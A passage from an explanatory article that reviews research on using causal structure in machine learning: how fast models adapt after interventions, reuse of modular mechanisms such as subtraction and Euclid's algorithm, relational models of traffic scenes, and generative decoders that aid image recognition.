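| On the cause: X is now 1 in 80% of cases | P(X = 1): 50% to 80% | P(Y = 1): 50% to 74%; P(X = 1 given Y = 1): 90% to 97%; P(X = 1 given Y = 0): 10% to 31% |
| On the effect: Y is now 1 in 99% of cases, whatever X is | P(Y = 1 given X = 1): 90% to 99%; P(Y = 1 given X = 0): 10% to 99% | P(Y = 1): 50% to 99%; P(X = 1 given Y = 1): 90% to 50%; P(X = 1 given Y = 0): 10% to 50% |

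The count of changed numbers favours the causal model in both rows, but the speed of training depends more on how far the numbers have to move. Le Priol and colleagues use a standard bound on the average error after T training steps,

(D/c + 4c) / (2√T),

where c sets the size of the steps and D is the squared distance between the starting weights and the best ones. The models store probabilities on a logarithmic scale, where moving from 90% to 99% is a large change. On that scale, after the intervention on the cause, the squared distance for the causal model is 1.9 and for the reverse model 4.9. After the intervention on the effect, the figures are 52 and 31, so the reverse model has less far to go.

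This is because the causal model stores a separate distribution of Y for every value of X and has to move each of them to the new distribution. The reverse model has only one distribution of Y to move. It also has to learn that X and Y are now independent, but this takes the same amount of learning however extreme the new distribution is.

Le Priol and colleagues proved that, for variables with K possible values, intervening on the cause makes D at least K times as large for the reverse model as for the causal one. After an intervention on the effect, either model can have the advantage. They also trained both models on 100 random pairs of variables with 20 values each. In one version of the experiment, the causal model adapted faster than the reverse model after interventions on the cause and more slowly after interventions on the effect. The causal model was still faster on average when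 the two kinds of intervention were equally common.

That version was easy because the researchers' method of generating the pairs left traces of the causal direction in the ordinary data. When they removed those traces, the causal model had only a slight advantage after interventions on the cause, and neither model consistently adapted faster after interventions on the effect. Speed of adaptation is therefore an unreliable guide to causal direction when a learner most needs one, unless the learner also knows which variable the intervention changed.

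### Reusing mechanisms in new arrangements

A mechanism can be useful in a new environment even if its inputs have changed. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025), in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, give an example with digits. In the original environment, Y is usually the last digit of X₁ − X₂. In the new one, it is usually the last digit of X₃ − X₂. No selection of the inputs predicts Y in the same way in both environments, so a search for an invariant predictor would find nothing. But both environments use subtraction, so a system that has learned subtraction as a separate module can feed that module X₃ instead of X₁. It needs no new training examples to do this, provided someone specifies the change.

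Modules can also form chains. Euclid's method finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly replacing the larger with the remainder after dividing it by the smaller. For 9 and 6, the remainder is 3, and 3 divides 6 exactly, so the answer is 3. Each round takes the larger number, takes the smaller number and finds a remainder. A system that has learned a module for each of these three operations could calculate greatest common divisors without any examples of that task, if it could connect the modules correctly.

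Jalaldoust and Bareinboim prove a two-part bound on the error. For steps whose mechanism occurs in the original environment, the error shrinks with the number of examples from that environment, and there are usually many. For the other steps, it shrinks only with the number of examples from the new environment.

If nobody knows the graphs or which mechanisms match, their method tries every possibility and keeps the one that works best on held-out examples from the new environment. For the subtraction problem there are at most 98 candidates. The extra error from not knowing the structure is at most in proportion to

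√(T³ log T / n),

where T is the number of steps in the chain and n is the number of new examples. Short chains are therefore much easier to find. For numbers below 1,000, a chain that uses repeated subtraction has about 3,000 steps, while one that uses remainders has about 30. Keeping the same bound with the longer chain would take more than two million times as many examples.

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim tested the method on greatest common divisors of single digits. The original data had 15 variables that covered simple operations such as adding, taking the larger number and finding remainders. After about 20 worked examples of Euclid's method, the method did nearly as well as one given the correct structure. A model trained only on the worked examples still did worse after 1,000. With the same 1,000 examples, a neural version that replaces the exhaustive search with ordinary training had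 closed only about half of that gap. In another test, the last step was a multiplication that the original data did not contain, and the method did no better than a model trained only on the new examples.

These are very small problems. The theorems also assume that the variables have finitely many values and that there are no hidden confounders. The exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical as chains grow.

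Ejaz and Bareinboim apply the same idea to scenes with varying numbers of objects. Their relational neural causal model has one network for each kind of attribute, such as whether a car brakes, and uses that network for every car. The network takes counts of the relevant signals and pedestrians in each state as input, so it can handle any number of them.

This alone does not solve the problem of predicting how a driver will respond to two signals for the first time. With one signal, a driver who responds to any "walk" signal behaves the same as one who responds only to an odd number of them. Ejaz and Bareinboim show that a more detailed graph can solve this problem. Suppose the graph includes the assumption that a driver responds only to whether any signal shows "walk". Two signals then reduce to a single yes or no, which the scenes with one signal already cover, and the assumption rules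 out the driver who responds only to an odd number.

They tested the model on simulated traffic without giving it that extra detail. After training on 10,000 observations of one scene, it had to predict how likely each car in another scene was to brake if someone made all the pedestrians in that car's path cross. When the training scene contained enough information, the model's squared error was often about a hundredth of that of networks without the causal or relational structure, including some that had trained on the second scene. As the theory predicts, the model failed when no car in training had more than one signal and the car in the test had two.

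### Learning to draw in order to recognise

Kong and colleagues applied their theory to images by modifying Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text by gradually removing noise. Their version receives the overall description at the start and more detailed descriptions of single objects as the picture takes shape. They also penalise overlap between the image areas of different objects during training, because their theory favours models in which few concepts interact.

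On 1,065 prompts with several objects, Kong and colleagues' new model scored 79.3, while the version of Stable Diffusion it started from scored 63.2 and the best rival they compared it with at this stage scored 74.9. But most of the improvement over the original probably came from changes other than the causal features. They had also replaced the part that processes the text and trained the model on new data, and when they removed the causal features, each of the five component scores fell by about two points or less.

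*Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2026) argues that learning to generate images can help a network recognise what is in them. The paper compares encoders, which turn an image into a description such as "penguin, desert", with decoders, which turn a description into an image. A system with a decoder can recognise an image by finding the description that reproduces it.

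Their theory assumes that an image is a sum of contributions from separate concepts, with a limited kind of interaction between them. In the simplest case there is no interaction, so

f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂),

where z₁ might describe the animal, z₂ the background and f the resulting image. Engineers can build a decoder in this form, and the form then holds for every pair, including a penguin in a desert that the network has never seen.

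An encoder has to undo the sum, and no equally simple rule describes how to do this. Brady and colleagues prove that when an image has far more pixels than there are numbers describing it, the slopes and curvatures of a correct encoder at any one image can take almost any values. The encoder has a regular structure only along the directions in which real images vary. The training data don't show those directions for new combinations, so engineers can't impose this structure for them.

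They tested this on computer-generated scenes with 32 kinds of animal and 10 backgrounds. The table gives the results for an encoder trained from scratch with labels:

| What the test combines in a new way | Accuracy on familiar combinations | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| An animal and a background | 100% | Under 0.1% |
| An animal and a texture | 100% | 65% |
| Two animals | 100% | 96% |

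The two animals never overlapped, so each pixel depended on only one of them. According to the theory, the encoder's task is much simpler in this case.

Brady and colleagues then used a decoder in two ways. In replay, the decoder generates images of familiar animals and backgrounds in new combinations, and the encoder trains on these images. In search, the encoder produces an initial description of an image, and the system adjusts the description until the decoder's output matches the image. Replay greatly improved accuracy on new pairs of animals and backgrounds, and search improved it further. Replay was not possible for textures, because the system had no separate description of texture to recombine, but search helped there too. The scenes were much simpler than ordinary photographs, and Brady and colleagues regard larger and more realistic scenes as an open problem.

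### More structure or more data

One objection to all these proposals is that general methods tend to overtake built-in structure as data and computing power grow. Brady and colleagues' results give this some support. Encoders also became good at new combinations when they started from networks pretrained on large image collections, and larger collections generally helped more. Kong and colleagues' design had little advantage at the larger scale of 4.8 billion weights, where it scored 84.9 and the best competitor scored 84.8. In Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, plain networks learned to combine modules that nobody had built into them when the networks were large enough and trained on enough tasks.

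The structured methods have succeeded mostly in small simulations, where researchers knew the causal graph because they had written it. To model a street or a hospital, someone would have to draw the graph, and a mistake in it could do more harm than having no graph.

A larger dataset may still leave the answer undetermined. If every car observed has one signal, ten million observations can't rule out a driver who responds to odd numbers of signals any better than 10,000 can. In Ejaz and Bareinboim's experiment, adding data from a second kind of scene restored accuracy that data from the first kind alone could not.

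The success of large image collections is compatible with this reply, because they usually contain more variety as well as more images. But more of the available data can't include a combination that has never occurred, such as two drugs that no patient has taken together.
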